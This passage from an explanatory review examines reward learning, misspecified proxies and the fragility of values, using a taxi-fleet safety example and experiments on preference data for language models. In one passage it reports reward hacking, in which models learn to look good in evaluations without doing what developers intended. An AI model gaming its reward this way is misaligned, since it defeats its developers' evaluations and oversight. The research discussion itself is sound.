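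| Behaviour with random errors | potential shaping and redistribution |
| Perfect comparisons of short pieces of behaviour | at least the scale of the reward, and in some worlds much more |
| Comparisons of short pieces with random errors | only the rewards for impossible events |

Noisy comparisons determine the most about the reward because, unlike perfect ones, they show the size of the differences between rewards. If every comparison is between complete runs from the usual starting points, the data again leave potential shaping undetermined, along with any rewards for situations those runs can't reach. The result in the last row depends heavily on people's errors following the formula exactly.

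Skalse and Abate show that when behaviour contains random errors, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the world stays the same, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank every policy in the same order. This guarantee no longer holds once the world changes. If 90% of mountain trips now end on ice, the first driver still values the route at 1, but the second values it at −0.6. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight change in how the world responds to actions in a single state can make the learned reward as wrong as their measure allows. This is a worst case, and Skalse and colleagues note that a similar result of theirs relies on rewards that can depend on where an action leads.

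Here, watching people in several environments does help. If the learner can tell from the two drivers' choices how much each values the route in each kind of weather, it has two equations for each driver's two unknown rewards. For the second driver, 0.5a + 0.5b = 1 and 0.1a + 0.9b = −0.6 have only one solution, a = 3 on a clear road and b = −1 on ice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof of a general version of this result. If the environments respond to actions in sufficiently different ways (their transition matrices are linearly independent), the learned reward will transfer, even if the learner hasn't identified it completely.

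*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that if the expert is slightly mistaken about the task, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own mistaken reward. The theory does not cover experts who never vary their behaviour, because it relies on the information in experts' errors.

Observing people in several environments can therefore distinguish rewards that would lead a rational person to act the same way in a single environment, but it can't distinguish a rational person from an anti-rational one with the opposite reward. Behaviour can also fail to show what a person believes, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats as a further source of uncertainty about what an agent will do in new circumstances. For example, a driver who slows down may dislike speed or think the road is icy.

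### A value that is missing from the list

Even a learner with the right planner and plenty of environments can go wrong if its features leave something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a machine that pursues an incomplete list of what a person cares about. A state of the world consists of the levels of k attributes, and the person always prefers more of each. The machine maximises a *proxy*, a substitute goal that depends on only some of the attributes. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so beyond some point the machine can increase one only by reducing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

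If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy must be at its lowest level, because otherwise the machine could reduce one further and use the freed resource to raise the proxy.

Whether this is bad for the person depends on the trade-offs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising an incomplete proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off if two conditions hold. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or very undesirable. This holds, for example, if further improvements in an attribute add less and less utility per unit of the resource they use, provided the attributes contribute separately to both utility and resource use. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough. The first condition is also necessary for the result to hold for every incomplete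 proxy.

#### Three attributes

Suppose a program manages a taxi fleet and divides a fixed budget among speed, comfort and safety. The three levels can add up to at most 3, and a level of x is worth 1 − 2^(−x) to the passengers. Each added unit therefore helps less than the one before, and each further unit below zero does more damage. The program can push safety below zero by neglecting the brakes and spending the money elsewhere. It starts with safety at 3 and the others at 0, and its proxy counts only speed and comfort.

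| Safety | Speed and comfort, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 3 | 1.75 | −5.25 |
| −5 | 4 | 1.88 | −29.13 |

At first the program raises the true value, because safety has more of the budget than it needs. The best allocation gives each attribute a level of 1, but the program continues past that point because lowering safety further still raises the proxy. Going from a safety level of 0 to −5 raises the proxy by only 0.58 and lowers the true value by about 30.

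If regulations keep safety from falling below zero, the program ends with a true value of 1.29, up from 0.88 at the start but below the best possible 1.50. An incomplete proxy is therefore not always harmful. This one is disastrous without the regulations because the program can keep reducing something valuable for ever smaller gains.

Values in this example have only three dimensions, and the program gets two of them exactly right. If ten channels governed human motivation, a machine that modeled nine of them perfectly could fail in the same way.

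#### Correcting the machine as it goes

One remedy is to make the machine leave every unlisted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In the taxi example, however, keeping safety at 3 would take up the whole budget, so the program couldn't improve anything. It is also hard to make a machine leave attributes unchanged when nobody has listed them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who updates the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the person lists the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resource they use. At first, an extra bit of speed or comfort is worth eight times as much as an extra bit of safety, so the original proxy is a good one. Once speed, comfort and safety all reach 1, an extra bit of each is worth the same, and the person has to stop the program or change the proxy.

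This guarantees improvement only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. A wasteful machine might greatly reduce safety for a tiny gain in speed, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most and least at each step, while all the others stay fixed, the process converges on the best possible state.

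With these remedies, the person doesn't have to list everything in advance, but must keep watching for unlisted things that become important. That is easier with ten attributes than with a thousand, so having few dimensions would help here too.

#### Why Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't rule this out

Abbeel and Ng seem much more optimistic about missing features, since the loss their guarantee allows grows only in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features miss. If that part never exceeds e in either direction, it can make the learner and the driver differ by at most 2e at each step, or 2e/(1−γ) in total. At γ = 0.99, an e of 0.01 leads to a loss of at most 2 out of a possible 100, while an e of 0.5 could lead to a loss of all 100.

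The two results agree when "largest" is taken over every state the machine could bring about, not just the ones people usually experience. In an ordinary taxi fleet, safety might vary between 2 and 4, and its value changes by only 0.19 over that range. At a safety level of −5, its value is −31, so e is large even though the missing feature seems unimportant in everyday use.

Their learner also tries to match the driver's feature totals instead of maximizing them, which makes it less likely in practice to reach an extreme outcome by sacrificing what it can't measure. The guarantee doesn't exclude such an outcome, though, because two policies with the same speed and comfort can differ greatly in safety.

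### Rarely noticed, but important

The usual evidence that values are low-dimensional is that a few dimensions explain most of the variation in people's choices. The taxi example also shows a weakness in this evidence. Suppose passengers compare taxi companies that score −1 or 1 on speed and on comfort and 2 or 4 on safety, with all combinations equally common. Speed and comfort then account for 99.2% of the variation in how much passengers value the companies and safety for 0.8%, so an analyst who kept only the dimensions that explain most of the variation would drop safety.

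Under the Bradley–Terry model, passengers would choose the safer of two otherwise equal companies about 55% of the time. It would take roughly 440 such comparisons to tell this from chance at the usual 95% level. With enough data, the learner would therefore discover that safety matters. But if it assumes that value rises in a straight line with safety, it will estimate that each unit of safety is worth 0.094 and predict a value of about 0.09 at a level of −5, where the true value is −31. A program that maximised this proxy would lower safety to about −2.8, for a true value of about −4.1, even though the proxy still values speed and comfort correctly. The program would do better with the right curve, but passengers' choices between safe companies reveal little about the curve outside that range.

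The share of variation that a dimension explains measures its importance among the options people have compared, but a strong optimiser can produce options far outside that range. If the test that adds dimensions to a model until its predictions stop improving uses only ordinary choices, it would find only the dimensions needed to predict those choices. An experimenter could make the test more informative by including extreme options, such as a very fast taxi without working brakes. Hypothetical questions allow this without putting anyone at risk.

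### Whether value is fragile

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom. It might fill the future with a single excellent experience, repeated forever. He argues that losing even one such value could remove almost everything worthwhile from the future. Like the taxi program, this mind has most of the dimensions right and pursues them without limit.

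The taxi example supports the argument when a value is missing from the proxy, but not when its weight is slightly wrong. Suppose the program's proxy includes all three attributes with the right curves, but gives safety half its proper weight. The program then sets speed and comfort to 1.33 and safety to 0.33, for a true value of 1.41, only 6% below the best possible. With a tenth of the proper weight, the true value falls to about 0.2, and with no weight it falls without limit.

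So a learner may not have to be very precise, provided it has found everything that matters and how each thing behaves at the extremes. This is easier if values have few dimensions, because there is less to find. But it also makes underestimating k dangerous, since a learner that stops at nine dimensions when there are ten has made the kind of mistake that does the most harm under strong optimisation.

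*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a more general theorem. A sufficiently capable machine that maximises a proxy for the true reward will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits about that reward. But a proxy never needs more bits than it takes to specify the true reward. If Yudkowsky's 1,000 bytes described human values exactly, a proxy containing those 8,000 bits would be perfect. The theorem can therefore apply only if the true reward takes an astronomical number of bits to specify, which contradicts Zarncke's premise about low-bandwidth channels.

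The same paper proves that a proxy with only a few bits can still be useful if the machine's capabilities are limited enough. In the taxi example, a program that could move only two units of the budget away from safety would stop at the best allocation.

The harm from stronger optimisation also depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes earlier work on choosing options with very high proxy scores, where the proxy differs from the true goal by a random error. The more common extreme errors are relative to extremely good options, the more the highest scores reflect errors. Eventually further optimisation achieves nothing, and with still more extreme errors it makes the outcome worse.

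A proxy can mislead even when it mostly measures the right thing. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a weighted average of an answer's true acceptability and some irrelevant quality that people happened to reward, such as a confident tone. Suppose acceptability has a weight of 0.8 and confident tone has a weight of 0.2. An answer with an acceptability of 0.6 and a tone score of 0 gets 0.48, while one with an acceptability of 0.4 and a tone score of 1 gets 0.52, so a system that always picks the higher score will choose the worse answer.

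Language models show the same pattern in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that training against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a better reward model. But the failures are usually less dramatic than in the taxi example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that they rarely look like a total collapse, and that the model instead learns to look good in evaluations without doing what its developers wanted. This somewhat weakens the most extreme version of the fragility argument, but it also makes it harder to correct the proxy along the way, which depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong.

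## Controlled experiments with simulated and human teachers

Proofs about the number of examples have to cover the worst case, but experiments can test more ordinary cases. The experimenter writes down a reward, has a simulated teacher act on it, and counts how many examples a learner needs to learn the reward. Because the experimenter chooses the reward, they can change its number of features and measure the effect, but they can't find out how many features human values have. Real people's rewards aren't known, so experiments with them mostly measure how well a learner predicts their answers.

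### A grid with 64 regions

Abbeel and Ng used a grid world of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, about six of which carried a reward. The agent moved one cell at a time, and 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. The teacher always followed the best policy. One learner received all 64 features, while another received only the features with nonzero weights, but not the weights themselves.

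Abbeel and Ng plotted the learners' performance against the number of demonstrations, from one to 100,000. The learner with all 64 features came close to the expert after only a few demonstrations, and the one given the list of features that mattered needed even fewer. These scores slightly overstate performance, because each comes from the policy that did best on the true reward among those the algorithm found.

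The 2004 bound is far higher. There are about six rewarding regions, their weights add up to 1, and the best is typically worth about 0.3 per step, so at γ = 0.99 no policy can earn much more than 30. To guarantee at least 90% of that with 95% confidence, the bound requires about 1.1 million demonstrations for 64 features and about 73,000 for six. But this expert presumably heads for a good region and stays there, so the learner can get most of what it needs from a few runs.

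The teacher's values are the same for both learners, so the comparison varies d, the length of the list, while k, the number of features that matter, stays fixed. It measures how much harder it is to learn the values without knowing which features matter, for an algorithm that doesn't favour sparse weights.

The other methods in the experiment show how much a short list helps. One copied the expert's action in every cell that the demonstrations covered and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations because it had to learn each cell separately. Two others used a single rule for all the cells in a region, and they never matched the expert because the best move depends on where in the region the agent is.

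### Two minutes of driving

The driving simulator experiment tested the same algorithm with a human teacher. The car travels at 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other traffic, and can drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Five features record its position across the road, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles: avoiding collisions, hitting as many cars as possible, keeping to the right lane but leaving the road to avoid cars, driving off the road but returning to hit cars, and staying in the middle lane regardless of traffic.

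The learner imitated all five styles. When the teacher aimed for collisions, it spent 12% of the (discounted) time in them, and the learner spent 13%. When the teacher avoided collisions, both figures were close to zero. The match was looser for features that mattered less to the style. For example, the teacher that aimed for collisions spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learner spent only 32%.

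The 2004 bound is about 19,000 demonstrations for 15 features and a tolerance of 10% of the maximum reward, and the learner had one. But nobody wrote down a true reward for these styles, so Abbeel and Ng couldn't measure how much reward the learner lost. They also inspected the policies from 30 rounds of the algorithm and chose among them. Choosing one of 30 policies can add almost five bits of information about the intended style to what the demonstration provides.

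The five styles were deliberate caricatures, each with one or two priorities. A driver who balanced all fifteen features would be a harder test.

### Searching 200 directions in a neural network

Current reward models are usually neural networks with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of one weight per feature. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a method that gives the learner fewer numbers to adjust. The standard network in the paper has two hidden layers of 64 units, so it has more than 4,000 parameters, but after a short warm-up the learner adjusts only 200 numbers.

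In the warm-up, the learner trains the whole network on eight comparisons for 420 small steps. It discards the first 20 steps, then saves a snapshot of the parameters at every other step. It uses these 200 snapshots to extract the main directions in which the parameters moved. Every later version of the network is the last snapshot plus a mixture of these directions, so the learner only has to find the mixture.

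To do this, it uses an extended Kalman filter, which engineers also use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter keeps an estimate of the 200 numbers and a record of how uncertain each one is and how their errors are related. It updates both after each answer, without going back to earlier answers. The record has 40,000 entries for 200 numbers and would have more than 16 million for the full network.

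Zhou and Biyik tested the method on twelve simulated tasks in which robots walk or run, a mechanical hand twirls a pen, or an agent finds its way through a maze. The learner asked 60 further questions, each on a pair of 50-step stretches of behaviour. A program answered them using the task's true reward, but got 5% to 15% of them wrong. The researchers then measured the probability the learner gave to the right answers on 3,000 new questions.

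Over the whole course of learning, the method predicted significantly better than three of four rival methods. It predicted about as well as the fourth, but took 12 minutes instead of 13 hours. In a smaller test, the method typically gave the right answer a probability of about 80% with five sampled networks, compared with about 60% for five separately trained networks. With a hundred networks each, the figures were 77% and 73%, so much of the advantage disappeared when the rival had more computing power.

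This is evidence that a learner can manage with few adjustable numbers, but it doesn't show that the rewards have 200 dimensions, because the researchers chose that number. Sixty-eight answers carry at most 68 bits, which is too few to determine 200 arbitrary numbers, so much of the information must come from the starting guess. On one task, Zhou and Biyik also replaced the extracted directions with random ones. A few random directions did worse than the extracted ones, but larger numbers of them did as well or even better. If random directions work, the learner can probably manage with few numbers because the network is redundant, not because of anything special about the reward.

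The method did much worse with real people. When Zhou and Biyik repeated the experiment with crowd workers, neither their method nor the ones they compared it with predicted the workers' answers well. They suspect that the workers disagreed with each other, which a learner that assumes a single reward can't represent. Careless answers or a poor model of what people look at could also explain the result. With a simulated teacher, the experimenter can check the true reward to find out what went wrong, but this experiment had no true reward to check.

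Better predictions also didn't lead to better behaviour. Zhou and Biyik trained agents on the reward models learned from simulated teachers, and the agents performed about equally well whichever method had produced the model. They did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, or slightly worse, so even the less accurate models were apparently accurate enough for these tasks.

### Learners that share people's sense of similarity

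A learner can also get by with fewer examples if it knows which situations people regard as alike. For example, a learner that considers refusing to pay a taxi driver similar to stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper will expect someone who condemns the theft to condemn the refusal too. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested how much this helps.

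They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as these two, and recruited 400 people online. Half rated how similar pairs of actions were. The other half rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten aspects, with 20 people per aspect. The aspects were morality, compassion, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, enjoyability, difficulty, effect on social status, and effect on popularity.

Wynn and colleagues then took similarity ratings from a range of language models and gave each set to a simple learner, which predicted an action's score from the scores of similar actions. The learner trained on 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds. In each round, it chose one of ten available actions and received roughly the score that people had given that action. It then chose among the 25 actions it had never tried, without further feedback.

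The researchers measured how closely each language model's similarity ratings followed people's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-4 came closest, at 0.40, and the lowest models scored 0.06. The first results column in the table gives the correlation between this closeness and the learner's average score on the untried actions. The other columns come from a separate test that compared people's own similarity ratings with ratings based only on description length. A bad choice is one that people scored below 50.

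| Aspect | Correlation with closeness | Average score, human similarity | Average score, length similarity | Bad choices per 1,000, human similarity | Bad choices per 1,000, length similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 71 | 52 | 18 | 438 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 69 | 43 | 32 | 552 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 60 | 39 | 266 | 641 |
| Social status | 0.55 | 54 | 42 | 268 | 572 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 58 | 40 | 410 | 562 |
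| Popularity | 0.45 | 58 | 41 | 75 | 561 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 72 | 48 | 75 | 547 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 85 | 51 | 3 | 430 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 60 | 42 | 398 | 578 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 66 | 43 | 144 | 574 |

Sharing people's sense of similarity helped learners with nine of the ten aspects. For difficulty, Wynn and colleagues found no significant benefit on untried actions, and they suggest that difficulty depends too much on the individual. Even learners given people's own similarity ratings made many bad choices for compassion and enjoyability. There may have been few compassionate options, since most of the 50 actions are refusals or demands.

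These results show how well the learners chose after the same number of rounds, not how many examples each one needed. Wynn and colleagues counted examples in an earlier simulation with invented moral scores. The closer a learner's similarities were to the true ones, the fewer rounds it needed to pick the best available action five times in a row, with correlations between −0.61 and −0.74 for three kinds of learner. But the true similarities came from the moral scores, so the best-informed learners knew in advance which actions had nearly the same score, which is much of what they were supposed to learn. Learners whose similarities were too inaccurate did worse than a method that treated every action separately.

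Knowledge of similarity also requires data. The volunteers gave 28,000 similarity ratings but only 1,000 ratings for each aspect. Like the measure of distance in Chen and colleagues' model, though, the similarity ratings can be reused, and here they served all ten aspects. A language model can supply such ratings much more cheaply, though less accurately.

Wynn and colleagues also had nine language models play the morality game directly, by reading the descriptions and earlier scores. Most averaged less than one bad choice per game, and the worst averaged 2.9. The models had already learned a lot about what people approve of, so they had little left to learn from the scores. The scores were also easier to learn than any one person's values, because each was an average over 20 people, which largely cancelled out individual disagreements.

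### Choosing the questions

*Active learning* means using earlier answers to choose each new question, so as to learn as much as possible from it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says the learner should avoid lopsided comparisons and look for options whose features differ a lot.

When only one feature is involved, these two aims conflict. Suppose a feature has a weight of 1 and two options differ in it by x. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer gives p(1 − p)x² of information about the weight, where p is the probability of choosing the better option. This is about 0.01 for x = 0.2, 0.44 for x = 2.4 and 0.04 for x = 7. The most informative question has x at about 2.4, where people choose the better option about 92% of the time. One answer to it gives as much information as about 44 answers to the question with x = 0.2.

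With several features, the learner can satisfy both aims by offering options whose large differences cancel out. A driver may find a car that is much faster but follows much more closely about as attractive as a slower one that leaves more room. The driver's choice between them reveals a lot about how they trade speed against following distance. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses such near-ties to train reward models. In its experiments, the method consistently improved on existing ways of choosing questions.

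The learner doesn't have the weights beforehand, so it has to choose questions based on its current uncertainty about them. A common rule, *information gain*, scores each question by the learner's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the person's reward were known. It gives low scores to questions whose answers the learner can already predict and to questions the person would answer almost at random.

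How much choosing the questions helps depends on the learner. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, choosing them by information gain clearly helped a group of five separately trained networks, compared with asking random questions. For their own method, the improvement was a twelfth as large and not statistically significant. Two other common rules for choosing questions gave their method no advantage over random ones. With answers from crowd workers, choosing the questions helped none of the five methods.

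#### When each question takes two minutes

Choosing good questions matters more when each answer takes a long time to get. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) considers machines that assist people's movements, such as exoskeletons. The person has to try each setting before comparing it with the last one. At two minutes per trial, 200 comparisons take nearly seven hours. The learner also has to find out how each setting affects that person's body, such as how much energy they use.

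Their method selects the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about future comparisons, taking into account both what the person wants and what the machine's settings do. They tested it on 30 simulated users and varied the number of outcomes a user might care about. They report that it remained effective as this number changed and needed fewer trials than methods based on information gain alone.

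This experiment varies the number of dimensions more directly than most, and the rewards don't have to be weighted sums. Earlier, the number of examples needed to learn an unrestricted smooth reward seemed to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Park and Collins drew their simulated users' rewards from a family of mostly smooth random curves, and their learner assumed the same kind of smoothness. Its initial assumptions about its users were therefore correct, which might not be true for a learner facing real people.

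#### Questions about what the teacher neglected

Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that the robot can't tell from demonstrations alone whether the teacher doesn't care about that distance or just wasn't attending to it. The distance varies from one demonstration to the next in either case, so more demonstrations of the same kind won't resolve the ambiguity, but asking the teacher might.

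In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot sort its features into three groups before it asks any questions. It keeps what it learned about features the teacher handled consistently, assumes nothing about those the teacher seems to have neglected, and sets the weights of features that a language model labels irrelevant close to zero. Most of its uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so the usual rule for choosing questions automatically picks ones about them.

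They tested this with a simulated robot arm in two scenes, each with four features that mattered and four distracting objects. The robot started from ten demonstrations. When it could ask only a few questions, sorting the features first improved the results by up to 30.8% over ordinary active learning. In a study with real users, having the robot tell people which features to focus on also helped, and the two techniques worked better together than separately.

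The robot is now in much the same position as Abbeel and Ng's better-informed learner, except that it relies on a language model, which may be wrong, to identify the relevant features. When the robot tells people which features to focus on, it assumes that their answers reflect only those features. If the language model wrongly sorts a feature as irrelevant, no number of answers will restore that feature's weight unless somebody revises the sorting.

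### When the learner lacks a feature

In all these experiments, the researchers give the learner either a suitable set of features or a network that can form its own. If the teacher cares about something missing from the set, somebody has to add it.

Language is a quick way to supply missing features. Picking one feature out of 2,048 takes at least 11 comparisons, but a person can simply name it, even if it isn't on the list. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a robot uses spoken or written corrections to revise its features and demonstrations to set their weights, on the reasoning that words are better for saying what matters and demonstrations for showing how much. The robot still has to turn the words into something it can measure.

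A person can also teach the measurement, or feature, itself. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the teacher provides traces, short sequences that show a feature changing. The teacher can make a trace by moving the robot, as in an earlier method, or by changing its surroundings. The researchers varied the number of traces and compared the learned feature with the true one, for example in teaching a robot not to pass over a laptop. They made all the traces themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

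One of their cases is harder than adding another feature to a list, because the learner needs a feature that combines two facts, even though the person's rule fits into one short sentence. The robot should avoid the laptop when it carries an open cup, but not when the cup is closed. Suppose a learner uses only the distance to the laptop and whether the cup is open, giving each a weight and adding the results. The person doesn't mind open cups in themselves, so the second weight can't fix the problem. The learner will settle on a moderate penalty for being near the laptop, which is too weak for open cups and too strong for closed ones, and more examples of both will only make it more certain of that compromise.

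## Evidence from preference data for language models

Developers of language models have collected hundreds of thousands of comparisons between answers, which they use to train reward models. Nobody wrote down the reward behind these comparisons, so researchers have to estimate from the data how many dimensions it has. Their estimates run from one to about 150, largely because they count different things.

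### The main directions in which answers differ

To make a reward model, developers usually replace the last layer of a language model with a *reward head*. The rest of the network turns a prompt and an answer into an *embedding*, a list of d numbers, and the head multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. The reward is a weighted sum of d features, as in Abbeel and Ng's formula, but here the network produces the features, and nobody knows what most of them mean.

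Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for the main dimensions of these embeddings. They took 550,000 pairs of answers in which a person or a GPT model had marked the better one, and subtracted the rejected answer's embedding from the preferred answer's. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which the remaining variation is greatest, and so on. An embedding of 2,048 numbers has 2,048 such components. Each can serve as a reward head, and Luo and colleagues call the collection *Decomposed Reward Models*.

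An ordinary reward head trained on the same pairs served as the baseline for the first 100 components. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, the first component scored 73.5% and the trained head 73.3% with a network of two billion parameters. With a network of eight billion parameters, the scores were 86.9% and 86.2%. Later components often did better on particular qualities. The table shows accuracies for the smaller network and numbers the components from 1.

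| Quality tested | Trained head | Best component | Its position | Position of the best component in the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 76% | 82% | 33 | 1 |
| User-friendliness | 51% | 80% | 10 and 27 | 11 |
| Storytelling | 66% | 83% | 13 | 6 |
| Linguistic creativity | 82% | 89% | 13 | 38 |
| Scientific rigour | 88% | 88% | 35 | 1 |
| Humour | 69% | 96% | 10 | 8 and 38 |

The analysis hardly uses anyone's judgements, so its finding that one direction reproduces the overall judgement and about forty cover all the qualities supports the low-dimensional hypothesis less than it seems to. The analysis works with products of the numbers in each difference between a preferred and a rejected answer. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of both numbers in a product, so the product stays the same. If every annotator had made the opposite choice, the components would be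 exactly the same. Random labels would change them only through the average difference, which the analysis subtracts at the start. The components therefore describe how the answers vary, and finding out which end of a component people prefer requires further information.

The first component probably does so well because both networks were already reward models. Their earlier training had pushed good and bad answers apart, which would explain why the largest differences between embeddings lie along that direction. The match also can't show that preferences have only one dimension, because a reward head is a single direction however many considerations it combines.

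The positions of the later components also depend on the network. Scientific rigour is best captured by the 35th component in the smaller network and the first in the larger one, although the people and their answers are the same. The table also gives only the best of 100 components for each quality, on sets that can have little more than 80 questions. If 100 heads guessed at random on 84 questions, the best would typically get about 64% right. Chance can't explain the 96% for humour, but it could explain much of the improvement in linguistic creativity.

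#### Combining the components

Luo and colleagues also combined the 100 components to suit a new "user", which in their tests was one of the qualities in the table, not a person. They weighted each component by how well it alone predicted five example comparisons. This raised the smaller network's accuracy from 71% to 90% across the five qualities other than reasoning.

However, 100 random directions combined in the same way reached 85% in the smaller network, about 70% of the gain, so much of the benefit there seems to come from having many different heads to choose from. Random directions had also done well in Zhou and Biyik's robot experiments. The extracted directions were still clearly better in this study, especially in the larger network, where the best random set achieved only about a third of the gain.

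Using more than 100 components did not improve results further. Luo and colleagues suggest that the most meaningful directions are among the first 100, but the number of examples may also explain the limit. With only three examples, using fewer components could give better results, because the method had too little information to weight a larger number correctly.

Counting the named qualities is also an unreliable way to count dimensions. The weights for storytelling had a correlation of about 0.87 with those for humour and linguistic creativity, so these three names may describe little more than one dimension. The weight for safety, by contrast, was spread fairly evenly over the 100 components, so one word can stand for something that a network represents in many directions.

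### How many features a reward model keeps

In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao and colleagues kept a one-billion-parameter network fixed and used annotators' judgements to train only a reward head on its 2,048 features. Adding an ℓ₁ penalty, which sets many of the head's weights to zero, improved accuracy on new comparisons by at least 3%.

| Comparisons used | Features kept, first dataset | Features kept, second dataset |
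|---|---|---|
| 800 | about 92 (4.5%) | about 86 (4.2%) |
| 3,200 | about 154 (7.5%) | about 147 (7.2%) |

If exactly k features mattered, the number of features kept should eventually level off at around k. Here it grew by two thirds when the number of comparisons quadrupled. Two sample sizes aren't enough to show where the growth would end. If it continued at the same rate, all 76,300 comparisons in the first dataset would give about 490 features.

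The count grows because the penalty, which Yao and colleagues set to 0.5/√n, halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. The count therefore depends on a threshold that falls as the data grow, and is not an estimate of k. The two datasets come from different sources but give nearly the same counts, which suggests that the count depends more on the sample size and the penalty than on the annotators' values.

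Some of the features may also have entered by chance. The theorem that Yao and colleagues give for the faster error rate requires a penalty about 20 times as large, at 95% confidence and with the constants they use as an illustration. The number of useless features that get past the smaller penalty depends on the scale of the features. But chance probably doesn't explain the growth. When the number of comparisons quadruples, random noise halves along with the penalty, so about as many useless features should get through at both sample sizes. The additional features more likely have weak but real effects.

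The improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence of sparsity than it seems. A head with 2,048 weights trained on only 800 comparisons will fit a lot of noise, so almost any method that keeps the weights small should help, even if every feature matters a little. A penalty on the squares of the weights, which shrinks them without setting any to zero, would have been a more informative baseline than no penalty. When Yao and colleagues trained the whole network along with the head, the ℓ₁ penalty improved accuracy by only 0.9%. Presumably the penalty helped less because the network could then adjust its own features.

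#### Features that people can name

A more basic difficulty is that the 2,048 numbers in an embedding are arbitrary coordinates. Suppose annotators care only about politeness, and the network spreads politeness over 150 of these numbers. The reward head then needs 150 nonzero weights, so k = 150. Rewriting the embedding so that one coordinate measures politeness would reduce k to 1 without changing anyone's preferences.

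*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a *sparse autoencoder* to look for more natural features. This is a network that learns to rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set, and people can often put these features into words. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, applied the method to six widely studied datasets and selected the concepts that best predicted which answer people preferred. In each dataset, five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal. The later version covers seven datasets and again attributes most of the signal to a few features.

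This is the best evidence from pooled comparisons that preferences have few dimensions, since it uses people's judgements and doesn't depend on the network's coordinates. But the concepts describe properties of answers, not people's motives for preferring them. One concept is having several paragraphs with headings. People who like such answers may care about clarity, thoroughness or signs of effort, so a single concept can reflect several considerations, and a consideration such as wanting a usable answer can underlie several concepts.

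A model that captures much of the signal still misses some of it, and a powerful optimiser could do great damage by ignoring the missing part, as the taxi program ignored safety.

### Dimensions that real users share

Estimating the shared rank, r, requires knowing which person gave each answer. *LoRe* tested its shared base rewards on two datasets that record this. In the first, 40 paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. Half supplied the comparisons for learning the base rewards, and the other half served as newcomers. The second dataset, PRISM, records conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Excluding people with too few conversations left 643 in each half.

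The table gives the accuracy on newcomers' other comparisons.

| Data | Comparisons from each newcomer | One reward for everybody | Mixture of base rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons from each earlier worker | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons from each earlier worker | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM conversations | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The improvement on PRISM is surprisingly large given that four answers contain at most four bits, enough to choose among 16 mixtures. Some of it may come from averaging several base rewards, which could make predictions steadier even with no information about the newcomer. But accuracy for newcomers rose steadily with the number of answers they gave, so at least part of the improvement comes from learning about the individual. On the Reddit data, the advantage over a single reward shrank from 6.2 percentage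 points to 2.4 when the earlier workers supplied more comparisons, so part of the initial advantage may have come from using scarce data better rather than from capturing differences between people.

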